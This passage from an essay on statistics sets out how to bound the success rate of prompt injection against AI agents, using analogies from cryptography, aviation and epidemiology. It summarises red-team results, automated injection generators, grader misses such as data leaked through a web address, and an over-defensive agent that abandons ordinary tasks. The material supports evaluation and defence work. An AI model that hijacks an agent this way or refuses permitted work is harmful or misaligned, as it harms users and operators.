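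BIKE had both kinds of rare decoding failure that coding theorists worry about. Certain error patterns, known as near codewords, violate so few checks that the decoder tends to get stuck on them, and they contribute significantly to the error floor. The decoder also fails unusually often for certain keys, known as weak keys. The first classes of weak keys found were so small that they hardly affected the average failure rate. A later class raised that average at the lowest security level to at least 2^-117, about 2,000 times the limit of 2^-128, and so defeated BIKE's claim to IND-CCA2 security.

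At a failure probability of 2^-117, random testing would need more than 10^35 decryptions on average to produce one failure (own calculation). Studying the structure of the keys is far more efficient. If failures within a weak class of keys are common enough to count, multiplying that class's failure rate by its share of all keys gives a lower limit on the average failure rate. The same calculation applies to the invented agent with three possible attacks, where attack C contributes 0.0001 × 0.8 to the average even if the red team never runs it.

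BIKE's designers responded with a decoder that is more cautious about flipping bits in its early rounds. Their results indicated that the new decoder greatly reduced the problem, but they could test it only on weak keys whose failure rate was still high enough to measure. Other researchers then modelled how the decoder gets stuck near those troublesome patterns. Using this model, they predicted that blocks about 9% longer would lower the failure rate for typical keys to 2^-129.5, just under the limit.

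In March 2025, NIST chose HQC over BIKE for standardization. Alagic and colleagues call HQC's stable failure-rate analysis "the decisive factor". BIKE has smaller keys and ciphertexts, while HQC generates keys and decrypts faster, but NIST thought either profile would suit most applications, so performance didn't decide the choice. NIST found the recent results promising and did not conclude that a modified BIKE would be insecure. However, earlier estimates had been wrong, and one such error had led to an attack as late as the fourth round. The error floor was part of this uncertainty, but the demonstrated problem came from the weak keys, and the error-floor model produced BIKE's most reassuring estimate.

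Researchers have since tried to make such decoders more predictable and more reliable. The decoder in *BF-Max* (2025) flips only one bit per round, the one involved in the most failed checks. Simulations in *Near-Codewords Aware Bit Flipping Decoding of QC-MDPC Codes* (2026) show that a decoder designed around near codewords can fail significantly less often, especially in the error-floor region. Both papers came too late to affect NIST's decision. According to the summary of Paolo Santini's talk in *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026), doubts about decoding failures were arguably the main obstacle to BIKE's standardization.

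### The same limit in flight software

Aviation engineers ran into the same problem with a less strict requirement. The one they quote most often for civil aircraft is fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour of operation. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years (own calculation).

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (NASA, 1993), Butler and Finelli considered several ways around this. Their example is a system that is allowed a failure probability of 10^-9 during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10^10 hours. Testing a single copy would take 1.1 million years on average to produce one failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

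Faster testing helps only if the real system receives inputs slowly. A flight-control system receives at least ten a second, so the requirement is less than 3 × 10^-15 per input. If the system received one input a day and a test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait would fall to 1.3 years. AI agents are closer to this slow system if they rarely encounter an injection and a laboratory can attack many copies in parallel. Their requirement per encounter can then be much less strict than flight software's per input.

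Another approach is to fix each fault when it appears, fit a curve to the improvement and project it forward. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.00077 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the fitted line and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement. Even if the line stayed straight, the expected time to find the 23rd would be 340,000 years. A red team whose developer patches every successful injection has a similar problem, because the remaining weaknesses tend to be those that rarely show up in tests.

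Engineers can also run three separately written versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But programmers often make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and two or more versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict.

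Testing can't rule out such joint failures at the required level either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Joint failures are then roughly a thousand times more frequent than if the versions failed independently, yet a hundred years of testing would probably not produce any. The same objection applies to an agent with two safeguards, such as a trained model behind an input filter. If each misses 1% of attacks, multiplying the rates gives a joint miss rate of 1 in 10,000, which is correct only if attacks that fool the filter are no more likely than others to fool the model.

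### What prior evidence can add

A Bayesian analysis leads to the same limit. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider an observer who starts out knowing nothing about a program's failure rate. After t hours without a failure, the observer should give the program an even chance of running for another t hours without one. Concluding that the median time to the next failure is 10^9 hours therefore requires 10^9 hours of failure-free testing. The uniform prior gives a similar result for agents. After 300 clean attempts, there is an even chance that the next 301 will all be clean (own calculation).

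A strong prior reduces the testing needed, but most of the confidence then comes from the prior, as with the new contrast agent. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand. With the simplest form of their prior, that person must already believe the median is 999,000 hours before the test begins (own calculation).

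They then ask what could justify such a belief. A developer's track record provides only limited support. If ten earlier products all met the requirement, their formula gives a probability of 11/12 that the next one will too. This assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that someone could establish that those met the requirement. A proof can contain mistakes, and it applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may leave out something important. Combining different kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim, but they don't think it is enough to establish ultra-high reliability.

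Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject almost two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They added that good design practice supports the claim that the software contains no relevant fault at all, and isn't direct evidence for a particular small failure probability. For an agent, having no relevant fault corresponds to p = 0.

Suppose engineers are 90% sure that an agent's software leaves no way to send data out, and 3,000 attempts to make it do so have all failed. If there is a gap after all, the uniform prior gives the next attempt a 1 in 3,002 probability of success. The overall probability is at most a tenth of that, or about 1 in 30,000. The engineering argument therefore lowers the estimate by a factor of ten, which would otherwise take another 27,000 failed attempts. To reach 2^-40 with the same 3,000 attempts, the engineers would have to put the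 probability of a gap below 3 in a billion (own calculations), and it is hard to see how anyone could justify that much certainty about software.

By 2011, cheaper computers had also made much longer simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini expected this to shift the problem to the test environment, including the part that checks whether outputs are correct. After enough attempts, doubts about the environment can easily outweigh the sampling error.

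Standards bodies have had to accept a gap between the reliability required and what testing can show. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronic systems, recommends probabilistic testing but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The avionics guidance that Littlewood and Strigini criticised in 1993 described good practice instead of setting a numerical target for software errors. They objected that good practice gives far less assurance than a 10^-9 requirement calls for.

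### What would be a reasonable target for an agent?

A developer can reply that a defence against prompt injection doesn't need a cryptographic target. Someone who breaks an encryption scheme may be able to read years of stored messages without anyone noticing. The damage from a hijacked agent depends on its permissions, and its operator may be able to notice the attack, stop the agent and undo some of the harm. Existing practice may also be far from perfect. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the overall risk because human surgeons make mistakes too. A company could likewise compare its agent with employees who sometimes fall for fraudulent emails, although one email rarely fools every employee.

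Safety engineers derive the target for a component from the acceptable risk of the whole system. The requirement of 10^-9 per hour, for instance, corresponds to a probability of about 0.1 that such a failure occurs at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An agent's target can be calculated in a similar way, by dividing the number of serious compromises an operator will accept by the number of injections its agents will encounter. If they encounter 10 million injections a year and the operator accepts one serious compromise in ten years, the target is 10^-8 per encounter. Supporting that target would take 300 million attempts without a successful attack, which would cost $3 million at a cent per attempt (own calculation).

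The operator can also change the system so that less depends on the model. British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s did not allow safety assessments to assume a failure probability below 10^-4 per demand for safety-critical software, so any further reduction in risk had to come from other protection. If a separate confirmation step stops 99% of the harmful actions that a hijacked agent attempts, the target for the agent in the previous example rises from 10^-8 to 10^-6. The test then takes 3 million attempts and costs $30,000 (own calculation). The red team should measure the 99% on attacks that get past the model, because an attacker who can convince the agent may also be able to convince the person who confirms its actions.

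Each kind of harm needs its own target probability, far lower for stolen credentials than for an unwanted but harmless email. Littlewood and Strigini consider it legitimate to accept more risk by setting a less stringent requirement, provided that the people who do so don't claim more than the technical evidence supports. They also reject a single numerical limit for all systems, though other authors have often attributed a limit of 10^-4 or 10^-5 to them.

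A less extreme target can be tested with a sample small enough to collect, but the result still applies only to the attacks that the red team drew. Unlike the sensors and pilots that supply inputs to flight software, an attacker searches for an input that makes the system fail. After finding one, such as attack C in the invented system, the attacker can plant it in all 10 million encounters. A usable target therefore has to specify the attacker's knowledge, access and budget along with the probability.

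## What if the attempts are not independent or the grader makes mistakes?

The bound 3/n assumes that attempts are independent and that the grader detects every successful attack. Red-team data usually violate both assumptions. A typical test includes many attempts in each of a few dozen scenarios. Attempts in the same scenario share a task, tools and an attacker's goal, so they tend to succeed or fail together. The grader is often a language model, which sometimes misses a success or reports one that didn't happen.

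### How correlation shrinks a sample

Suppose a red team makes m attempts in each scenario, with an average success probability p. If attempts in the same scenario have correlation ρ, one success raises the probability of another from p to p + ρ(1 − p). The first success makes no difference when ρ is 0, and all attempts in a scenario have the same outcome when ρ is 1.

The number of successes in a scenario has a variance made up of m individual variances, each p(1 − p), and m(m − 1) covariances, each ρp(1 − p):

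mp(1 − p) + m(m − 1)ρp(1 − p) = mp(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the attempts were independent, the variance would be mp(1 − p). The factor in brackets, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective number of attempts, which is the number of independent attempts that would estimate p equally well. Because ρ is multiplied by m − 1, even a weak correlation matters when m is large. With 200 attempts per scenario, a ρ of 0.01 gives a design effect of about 3.

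### The computer-use test of Claude Opus 5

In the computer-use test of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic optimised the attacker directly against the 14 scenarios. About 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one scenario. If the attempts had been independent, each scenario would have had a 34% chance (0.9946^200) of withstanding all 200 of its attempts, so about 9 of the 14 should have had at least one successful attack (own calculation).

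After one success, another attempt in the same scenario had about a 7.5% chance of succeeding (15/200), compared with an average of 0.54%. Solving 0.075 = 0.0054 + ρ(1 − 0.0054) gives a correlation ρ of about 0.07 between attempts in the same scenario. The design effect is then 1 + 199 × 0.07, or about 15, so the 2,800 attempts are equivalent to about 190 independent ones. Treating all 2,800 as independent would put the 95% upper bound on p at 0.8%, but dividing both successes and attempts by the design effect leaves about one success in 190, which raises the bound to about 2.5% (own calculations).

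For the other models in the same test, Anthropic's table shows how many scenarios broke, but not how the successes were divided among them. The design effect is smallest if the broken scenarios all had the same success rate, so the table still gives a minimum (last two columns are own calculations; all models in reasoning mode without additional safeguards):

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Design effect | Effective attempts |
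|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | about 15 | about 190 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | at least 5 | at most about 550 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | at least 12 | at most about 225 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | at least 16 | at most about 170 |

Anthropic describes Opus 5 as more robust here than Sonnet 5, and on these 14 scenarios it was. But the difference of 1.7 percentage points could easily be luck when generalizing to other computer-use scenarios, since its standard error is at least 1.1 points if the two models' results are unrelated (own calculation). Both models faced the same 14 scenarios, so comparing them scenario by scenario might show whether the difference is more than luck, but that requires results for each scenario.

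*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula that allows for the correlation without estimating ρ separately. For each scenario, the formula squares the difference between the number of successes and the number expected at the overall rate. The clustered standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares, divided by the total number of attempts. Opus 5 would be expected to have 1.07 successes per scenario, so the broken scenario contributes (15 − 1.07)², or 194, and the other 13 contribute 1.15 each. The total is 209, so the clustered standard error is √209 / 2,800, or 0.52%. This is 3.7 times the ordinary standard error of 0.14% (own calculations).

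Ratios of this size also occur in ordinary language-model tests. Miller found a ratio of 3.05 for a reading test with many questions about each passage, and 1.88 for mathematics problems translated into several languages. He recommends reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions. Software for this is easy to obtain, such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library that treats repeated answers to the same question as a cluster.

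The clustered standard error is itself a rough estimate, though, because there were only 14 scenarios and the attacker broke one of them. It could have been quite different if the attacker had broken one more.

For a developer who cares only about these 14 scenarios, the ordinary standard error is about right, provided that attempts within a scenario are independent. They are probably not independent if the attacker learns from its earlier attempts.

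### More attempts or more scenarios?

Making more attempts in the same 14 scenarios would hardly improve the general estimate. With a ρ of 0.07, the effective number of attempts cannot exceed 14/0.07 = 200. Making ten times as many attempts per scenario would raise it only from about 190 to 199, while spreading the original 2,800 attempts over 140 scenarios, with 20 in each, would raise it to about 1,200 (own calculations).

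Miller similarly notes that asking a model the same question repeatedly reduces the noise from its random answers, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Building a new scenario takes far more work than running another attempt, so a red team will usually want some repetition. It also needs repetition to find attacks that rarely work.

### Clustering when nothing succeeds

If no attempt succeeds, neither method works. The sample has no variation from which to estimate ρ, and the clustered standard error is zero, like the ordinary one.

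Suppose all 2,800 attempts had failed. Treating them as independent gives an upper bound of 0.11% on the success rate per attempt. Treating each scenario as a single draw gives 19.3%, but that is a bound on the share of scenarios the attacker could break in 200 attempts. Converting it to a rate per attempt requires an assumption about how often attacks succeed in a breakable scenario. If they succeed 7.5% of the time, as in the scenario that actually broke, the bound is 0.193 × 0.075, or 1.4%. This is close to the 1.6% that 190 effective attempts would give.

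Even when ρ is known, the bound depends on how success rates are distributed across scenarios. If they follow a beta distribution with the same ρ of 0.07, instead of being either 7.5% or zero, the bound falls to about 0.6% (own calculations). A red team that observed no successes can use a ρ estimated from an earlier model or from a test without safeguards, but it should say so and also report the scenario-level bound, which doesn't require ρ.

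### Thousands of copies of the same attack

Attempts in different scenarios can also be related, because they may use the same attack in different words. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a larger collection of attacks led to a weaker defence. The attacks came from PISmith and RL-Hammer, two language models trained by trial and error to write injections. After the small model Qwen3-4B was retrained on PISmith's 7,132 attacks, 19 of 40 tasks were broken at worst, compared with 11 after retraining on RL-Hammer's 4,282.

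With so few tasks, the difference of 20 percentage points has a 95% interval from about −1 to 41 points if the two results are treated as unrelated (own calculation). He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method, which gave three further comparisons. PISmith's collection again gave the weaker defence in two of them, but only by one task and two tasks, and it gave the stronger defence in the third by one task. That pattern alone would not be surprising if the collections were equally good.

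The attacks themselves give more direct evidence of repetition. A language model described how each successful attack worked, and an algorithm reduced the descriptions to a set of recurring strategies. Another language model then rated, from 0 to 1, how well these strategies explained attacks from a method that neither RL-Hammer nor PISmith had used. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's rating levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising after the first two of nine stages, although both kept finding successful attacks. A version that He and colleagues rewarded for finding new strategies reached about 0.60. The ratings depend on a language model's judgement and a single family of unseen attacks, so they measure coverage only roughly.

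Both tools included incentives for variety, but these were based on an attack's text rather than its strategy, so a tool can satisfy them just by changing the wording.

Unsuccessful attempts can be just as repetitive. Suppose a red team makes 3,000 attempts without a success, using 20 strategies with 150 wordings each. If the outcomes of different wordings of the same strategy have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 75.5, and the sample is equivalent to about 40 independent attempts. The zero-failure bound is then about 7% instead of 0.1%. If all wordings of a strategy always succeed or fail together, only the 20 strategies count, and the bound is 14% (own calculations). Red teams should therefore group all their attempts, including unsuccessful ones, by strategy as well as by scenario.

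### Successes that the grader misses

Grader sensitivity, s, is the probability that the grader records a real attack success as a success. If the grader raises no false alarms, it records an attempt as a success with probability ps, so the probability that it records no successes in n attempts is (1 − ps)^n. Setting this to 5% gives ps ≈ 3/n, so the bound on p becomes about 3/(ns). For 300 attempts, the bound is 1% with a perfect grader, 1.1% with a sensitivity of 90% and 2% with a sensitivity of 50%.

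Epidemiologists use this reasoning to show that an infection is absent from an area. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* gives the general form, in which a test comes back positive with probability ps + (1 − p)(1 − c), where c is the specificity, the probability that the test is negative when there is no infection. For a red team, c is the probability that the grader marks a failed attempt as failed.

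The red team has to measure s, but a well-defended agent may produce no successful attacks to test the grader on. The team can instead use successful attacks on an older model, or have a person make the agent's software carry out the forbidden action. If the grader catches all of 50 such cases, s is at least 94% with 95% confidence. If it catches all of 10, the lower limit is 74%.

An analyst who combines this limit with the bound on p should use 97.5% confidence for each, so that the combined bound has at least 95% confidence. With 300 clean attempts, the combined bound is 1.3% after 50 test cases and 1.8% after 10 (own calculations).

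These figures assume that the test cases resemble the successes that occur in practice. A program that checks whether the agent sent a forbidden email will catch every planted email but miss an agent that puts the same data in a web address. Its sensitivity to such attacks is zero, and running more attempts will not change that.

Reading some of the attempts that the grader marked as unsuccessful can reveal such gaps, but a purely random audit is inefficient. If a reviewer reads 300 of 3,000 transcripts and finds no missed success, they can conclude only that misses make up at most about 1% of attempts. That is ten times the 0.1% that the full sample would support with a perfect grader. To confirm 0.1% with a random audit alone, the reviewer would have to read all 3,000. It makes sense to read a random sample for surprises and to look especially closely at transcripts in which the agent mentioned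 the injection or used an unexpected tool.

### False alarms

A grader that wrongly flags 1% of unsuccessful attempts will report about 30 successes in 3,000 attempts even if every attempt fails. With this grader, a measured rate of 1% is therefore no evidence that any attack worked. *LongPIBench*'s control runs showed a related problem, but in those runs the model did produce the attacker's output, whereas here the grader reports successes that did not happen.

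*Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* addresses this floor in surveys for a tapeworm infection. It calculates the most positive tests a survey can contain and still support, with 99% confidence, the claim that prevalence is below a target. For 3,000 attempts, a target of 0.1%, a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the formula allows at most 21 flags. An immune agent would produce 30 flags on average and pass only about one time in twenty (own calculation).

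In practice, a large proportion of the successes a grader flags can be wrong. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) submitted every apparent success against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to five other language models and counted it only if at least four agreed. Between 15.5% and 59.9% of the apparent successes survived, depending on the target and the type of attack, so at the lower end the original count was more than six times the confirmed count.

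The study tested jailbreaks, where a grader must decide whether a text is harmful, which is usually harder than checking whether an agent sent an email. The first grader also guided the attacker's search, where an occasional false alarm does little damage. The panel can also be wrong. Of all the apparent successes in the study, including those against a third model, one judge called only 20% harmful, while the other four called between 58% and 67% harmful. The panel saw only attempts that the first grader had flagged, so it could not identify successful attacks that the first grader had missed.

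### Correcting a rate

If s and c are known, the recorded success rate r can be corrected. The recorded rate is r = ps + (1 − p)(1 − c), and solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978:

p = (r + c − 1)/(s + c − 1)

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% flags 60 of 3,000 attempts, a rate of 2%. The corrected estimate of the success rate is (0.02 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.01/0.89, or 1.1%. At that rate, about half the flags are false alarms, and the grader missed about three real successes.

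When the rate is small, this correction is sensitive to small errors in the specificity. If the specificity were 98.5% instead of 99%, the estimate would fall to 0.56%, and at 98% it would be zero (own calculations). *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of the same problem. Of 225 pregnant people in an East African survey, 12 (5.3%) had a positive rapid HIV test. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the specificity, because the study that measured it included only 32 people without HIV, 31 of whom tested negative.

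In *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) criticise the usual form of the correction for treating s and c as exactly known, and note that it often gives negative estimates. If the grader in the example had flagged only 20 attempts, the corrected success rate would have been −0.4% (own calculation).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted the method to language-model graders. The analyst estimates s and c from a calibration sample labelled by people, and the confidence interval includes the uncertainty in both. The calibration sample may contain a different share of successes from the test, as long as s and c are the same in both. This matters when successes are rare, because a random sample of a few hundred attempts might not contain any. Lee and colleagues also show how to divide the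 labelling between real successes and real failures. When real successes are rare, most of the labelling should go into checking for false alarms.

Measuring a false-alarm rate of 1% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 10,000 labelled unsuccessful attempts (own calculation). Reviewing the 60 flags takes much less labelling and is more accurate. Once a person has discarded the false alarms, the estimate is the remaining count divided by ns. With 30 confirmed successes, this is 30/(3,000 × 0.9), or again 1.1%. The Rogan-Gladen correction is more useful when there are thousands of flags and the success rate is well above the false-alarm rate.

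*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that using one set of calibration values for several models can bias comparisons between them if the grader is more accurate on some than on others. Suppose a grader's false-alarm rate is 1% on an old agent but 0.5% on its successor, perhaps because the successor describes its actions more clearly. If the 1% rate were used to correct both results, the successor would seem to have improved by about half a percentage point even if attacks worked equally often on both agents.

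### Retesting after a fix

After a successful attack, developers usually change the defence and run the same attacks again. If none succeeds this time, the zero-failure bound does not apply to the retest, because the attacks are no longer a random sample. The developer chose the fix because it stopped the attacks that had worked, and the others had not worked even before the fix.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 weaknesses and each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting each one, so that p is 1%. A red team makes 500 attempts and finds five weaknesses. The developer fixes all five, which lowers p to 0.995%, and none of the same 500 attacks works any more. Treating these as 500 independent failures gives an upper bound of 3/500, or 0.6%, which is false, and the same procedure would produce a false bound nearly every time. If the red team made 500 new attempts instead, there would be only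 a 0.7% chance of all of them failing (own calculations).

If the five successes had all come from one weakness, the same fix might have removed the whole problem. The retest would be clean in both cases, but the original sample can help to tell them apart. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, published a way to estimate the probability that the next attempt hits an undiscovered weakness. It divides the number of weaknesses seen exactly once by the number of attempts. The estimate is 1% for five weaknesses seen once each in 500 attempts, almost exactly what remains after the fix, and zero for one weakness seen five times, though that zero is subject to sampling error. The method requires the red team to recognise when two attacks exploit the same weakness, so rewordings have to be grouped first.

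The same system card warns that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". For example, pre-written attacks almost never worked on the agents that He and colleagues trained with their own method, but attackers who could rewrite an injection about 250 times succeeded on up to 4 of the 40 tasks, depending on the model.

Running the old attacks again is still useful, because a success would show that the fix doesn't work. To support a new bound, the red team has to freeze the repaired system and draw new attacks, preferably in scenarios the developer did not use while working on the fix. Attempts made before the fix don't count toward the new n.

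The retest should also include ordinary tasks without any injection, because an agent that gives up whenever a document looks suspicious will have a low attack success rate, but few people would want to use it. When He and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B on recordings of correct behaviour under RL-Hammer's attacks, the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 40% to 15%.

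## Can importance sampling measure failures that plain sampling never sees?

Importance sampling can measure failures far too rare for plain sampling to find. Plain sampling draws attempts directly from the attack distribution, so measuring a failure probability of one in a million to within about 10% would take 100 million attempts, nearly all of which would produce no failure. Importance sampling instead draws from a proposal distribution in which failures are common, then reweights the results to recover the original probability. For this to work, the proposal has to produce the kinds of failure that account for most of that probability, and the red team has to know how probable each attempt was under the attack distribution.

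### The estimator

Let p(x) be the probability of input x in the original distribution, and let F(x) be 1 if the defence fails on x and 0 if it holds. The failure probability p is the sum of p(x)F(x) over all inputs. The red team draws n inputs x₁, …, xₙ from a proposal distribution q(x) and computes

estimate = (1/n) × Σ F(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Importance sampling weights each input x by p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution and q is the proposal. If the proposal makes an input 1,000 times as likely, a failure on that input counts as one thousandth of a failure.

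On average, one draw contributes the sum over all x of q(x) × F(x) × p(x)/q(x). The two q(x) cancel and leave the sum of p(x)F(x), which is p, so the estimate is unbiased. This requires q(x) > 0 for every failing input that can occur. If the proposal never draws some failing input, that input's probability is missing from the sum and the estimate is too low on average. Inputs on which the defence holds contribute zero, so the proposal can leave them out.

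The variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × [Σ F(x) × p(x)²/q(x) − p²]

The estimator's variance becomes large when the proposal draws some failing input much less often than the original distribution would. The ideal proposal is q(x) = p(x)F(x)/p, which draws only failing inputs, in their original proportions. Every weight then equals p, so the variance is zero and a single draw gives the exact answer. Constructing this proposal requires already knowing p and all the failing inputs, so practical methods try to approximate it.

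### An example, and a region it misses

Suppose one input in 10,000 belongs to a special class, such as emails with an unusual type of attachment. The defence fails on 1% of that class and never on other inputs, so p is 10^-4 × 0.01 = 10^-6. The relative error of plain sampling with n draws is about 1/√(np), so getting it down to 10% takes about 100 observed failures, or 10^8 draws.

A better proposal draws from the special class half the time and from ordinary inputs the other half. Special inputs then have a weight of 10^-4/0.5, or 0.0002. In 20,000 draws, about 10,000 are special and about 100 of those fail, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.0002/20,000 = 10^-6. The relative error is again about 10%, with 5,000 times fewer draws (own calculations).

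Now add a region that nobody suspects. It lies among the ordinary inputs, has a probability of 10^-5, and the defence always fails there. The true p is now 1.1 × 10^-5. The proposal draws ordinary inputs only half as often as before, so each draw has a chance of about 5 in a million of landing in the region. For 20,000 draws, the results are as follows (own calculations):

| Draws from the unsuspected region | Probability | Estimate of p |
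|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | about 10^-6 |
| One | 9% | about 10^-4 |
| Two or more | 0.5% | 2 × 10^-4 or more |

Nine times out of ten, the estimate is 11 times too low. Its 95% interval is narrow, from about 0.8 to 1.2 millionths, because the standard error reflects only the inputs the team drew. When the team hits the region, the one failure has a weight of 2 and the estimate is about nine times too high. The average over many repetitions is exactly right, as the derivation shows, but almost no single estimate is close to the true value.

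The sample does support a correct upper bound. About 10,000 ordinary inputs produced no failure, so by the rule of three the failure rate among ordinary inputs is at most 0.03%. This means p could be as high as 3 × 10^-4, which is 300 times the estimate. If all 20,000 draws had come from the original distribution without a failure, the bound would have been 1.5 × 10^-4, half as high (own calculations). In this example, importance sampling gives a precise estimate of the failures the team suspected but a looser bound on the ones it didn't. A team that publishes the small estimate as the total failure probability assumes that ordinary inputs are safe.

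The same thing can happen when the definition of failure changes after the test. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a small story-writing model produces text that a classifier scores as highly toxic. Two methods that draw from a proposal came within 8% of the reference value. The researchers then lowered the threshold so that milder texts also counted, and reused the same samples. The reference probability rose to 2.9 × 10^-4, but the two methods gave 1.1 × 10^-4 and 1.2 × 10^-4, about 60% too low, because their proposals had concentrated on the original kind of failure. A red team that revises its grading criteria should therefore build a new proposal and draw new samples.

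### Wu and Hilton's test with known answers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such methods on a problem where they could check the results. They estimated the probability that a random input makes a small language model output a particular target token, which is a word or piece of a word. They used three models, with one, two and four layers. Each model reads a sequence of tokens, gives every one of the 48,262 tokens in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and outputs the token with the highest logit.

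The inputs came from eight distributions, including hexadecimal characters, Spanish words and Python code that ends in a colon. The tokens in an input were independent, so the input's probability, p(x), was the product of their probabilities. For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran 2^32 random inputs, about 4.3 billion, and counted how often the model output each token. They picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each estimation method got about 2^16 (65,536) calls to the model. With that many calls, plain sampling would usually not produce the target token even once. The reference probabilities from the 4.3 billion runs are rough at the lower end, since a token with a probability of 10^-9 is expected to appear only about four times (own calculation).

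Two of the four methods were forms of importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) starts with a batch of 256 inputs from the original distribution. For each input, it computes the gradient of the target token's logit, which shows roughly how much that logit would change if a different token were at each position. It averages these gradients, giving recent batches more weight, to get a score s for each token at each position. To form a new proposal distribution, it multiplies each token's original probability by e^(s/T), where T is an adjustable setting, and rescales the results to add up to one. It draws the next batch from this distribution and repeats the process until it has drawn 256 batches. The final estimate is the average of the weighted estimates from all the batches.

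ITGIS treats each position separately, so it can't favour combinations, such as inputs whose last two tokens are the same. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) uses a proposal distribution over whole inputs, with q(x) proportional to p(x) × e^(L(x)/T), where L(x) is the target token's logit. MHIS can't draw from this distribution directly, so it takes a random walk through the inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to suggest a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to q(x) in the long run. It discards the first third of the walk and computes the weighted estimate from the rest. Wu and Hilton adapted the gradient step from an algorithm that searches for jailbreaks.

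Both methods return zero unless they find at least one input that produces the target token. The other two methods avoid this search by extrapolating from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) runs the model on 65,536 random inputs and records the last activations before the logits, 512 numbers per input. It transforms these activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then finds the shortest vector in the new space that would make the model output the target token. It splits each recorded vector into a part along that direction and a remainder. Combining every such part with every remainder gives 2^32 artificial vectors, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The estimate is valid only if the two parts are independent, which the transformation doesn't guarantee because uncorrelated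 quantities can still depend on each other.

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), the simplest method, records how far the target token's logit is below the highest logit on each random input. It fits a bell curve to these gaps and extrapolates to the point where the gap closes.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the loss r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An exact estimate has a loss of 0, one that is ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one that is ten times too low has a loss of 6.7 (own calculations). An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss, so they first adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to known probabilities. The average losses over the eight distributions were:

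| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

The constant guess represents plain sampling, which can't distinguish between these tokens. Importance sampling performed best at every model size, and GLD was hardly better than the constant guess. ITGIS did worse as the models grew, probably because larger models respond less linearly to their inputs.

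A second measure in the same paper, the squared error of the logarithm, is easier to interpret. For the four-layer model, it corresponds to a typical error of a factor of about 5 for MHIS, 9 for QLD and 14 for the constant guess (own calculations). So even the best method was often off by a factor of several, even after its estimates were adjusted to known answers. Results also varied a lot between distributions, with the loss of MHIS on the four-layer model ranging from 0.55 to 2.30.

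QLD improved with more samples but levelled off before it caught up with importance sampling, which suggests that QLD's independence assumption was the main problem. Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods of this type because searching for a failing input can be hopeless. Their example is a model that outputs a scrambled 256-bit string, the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero, but treating the hash as random immediately gives a probability of 2^-256.

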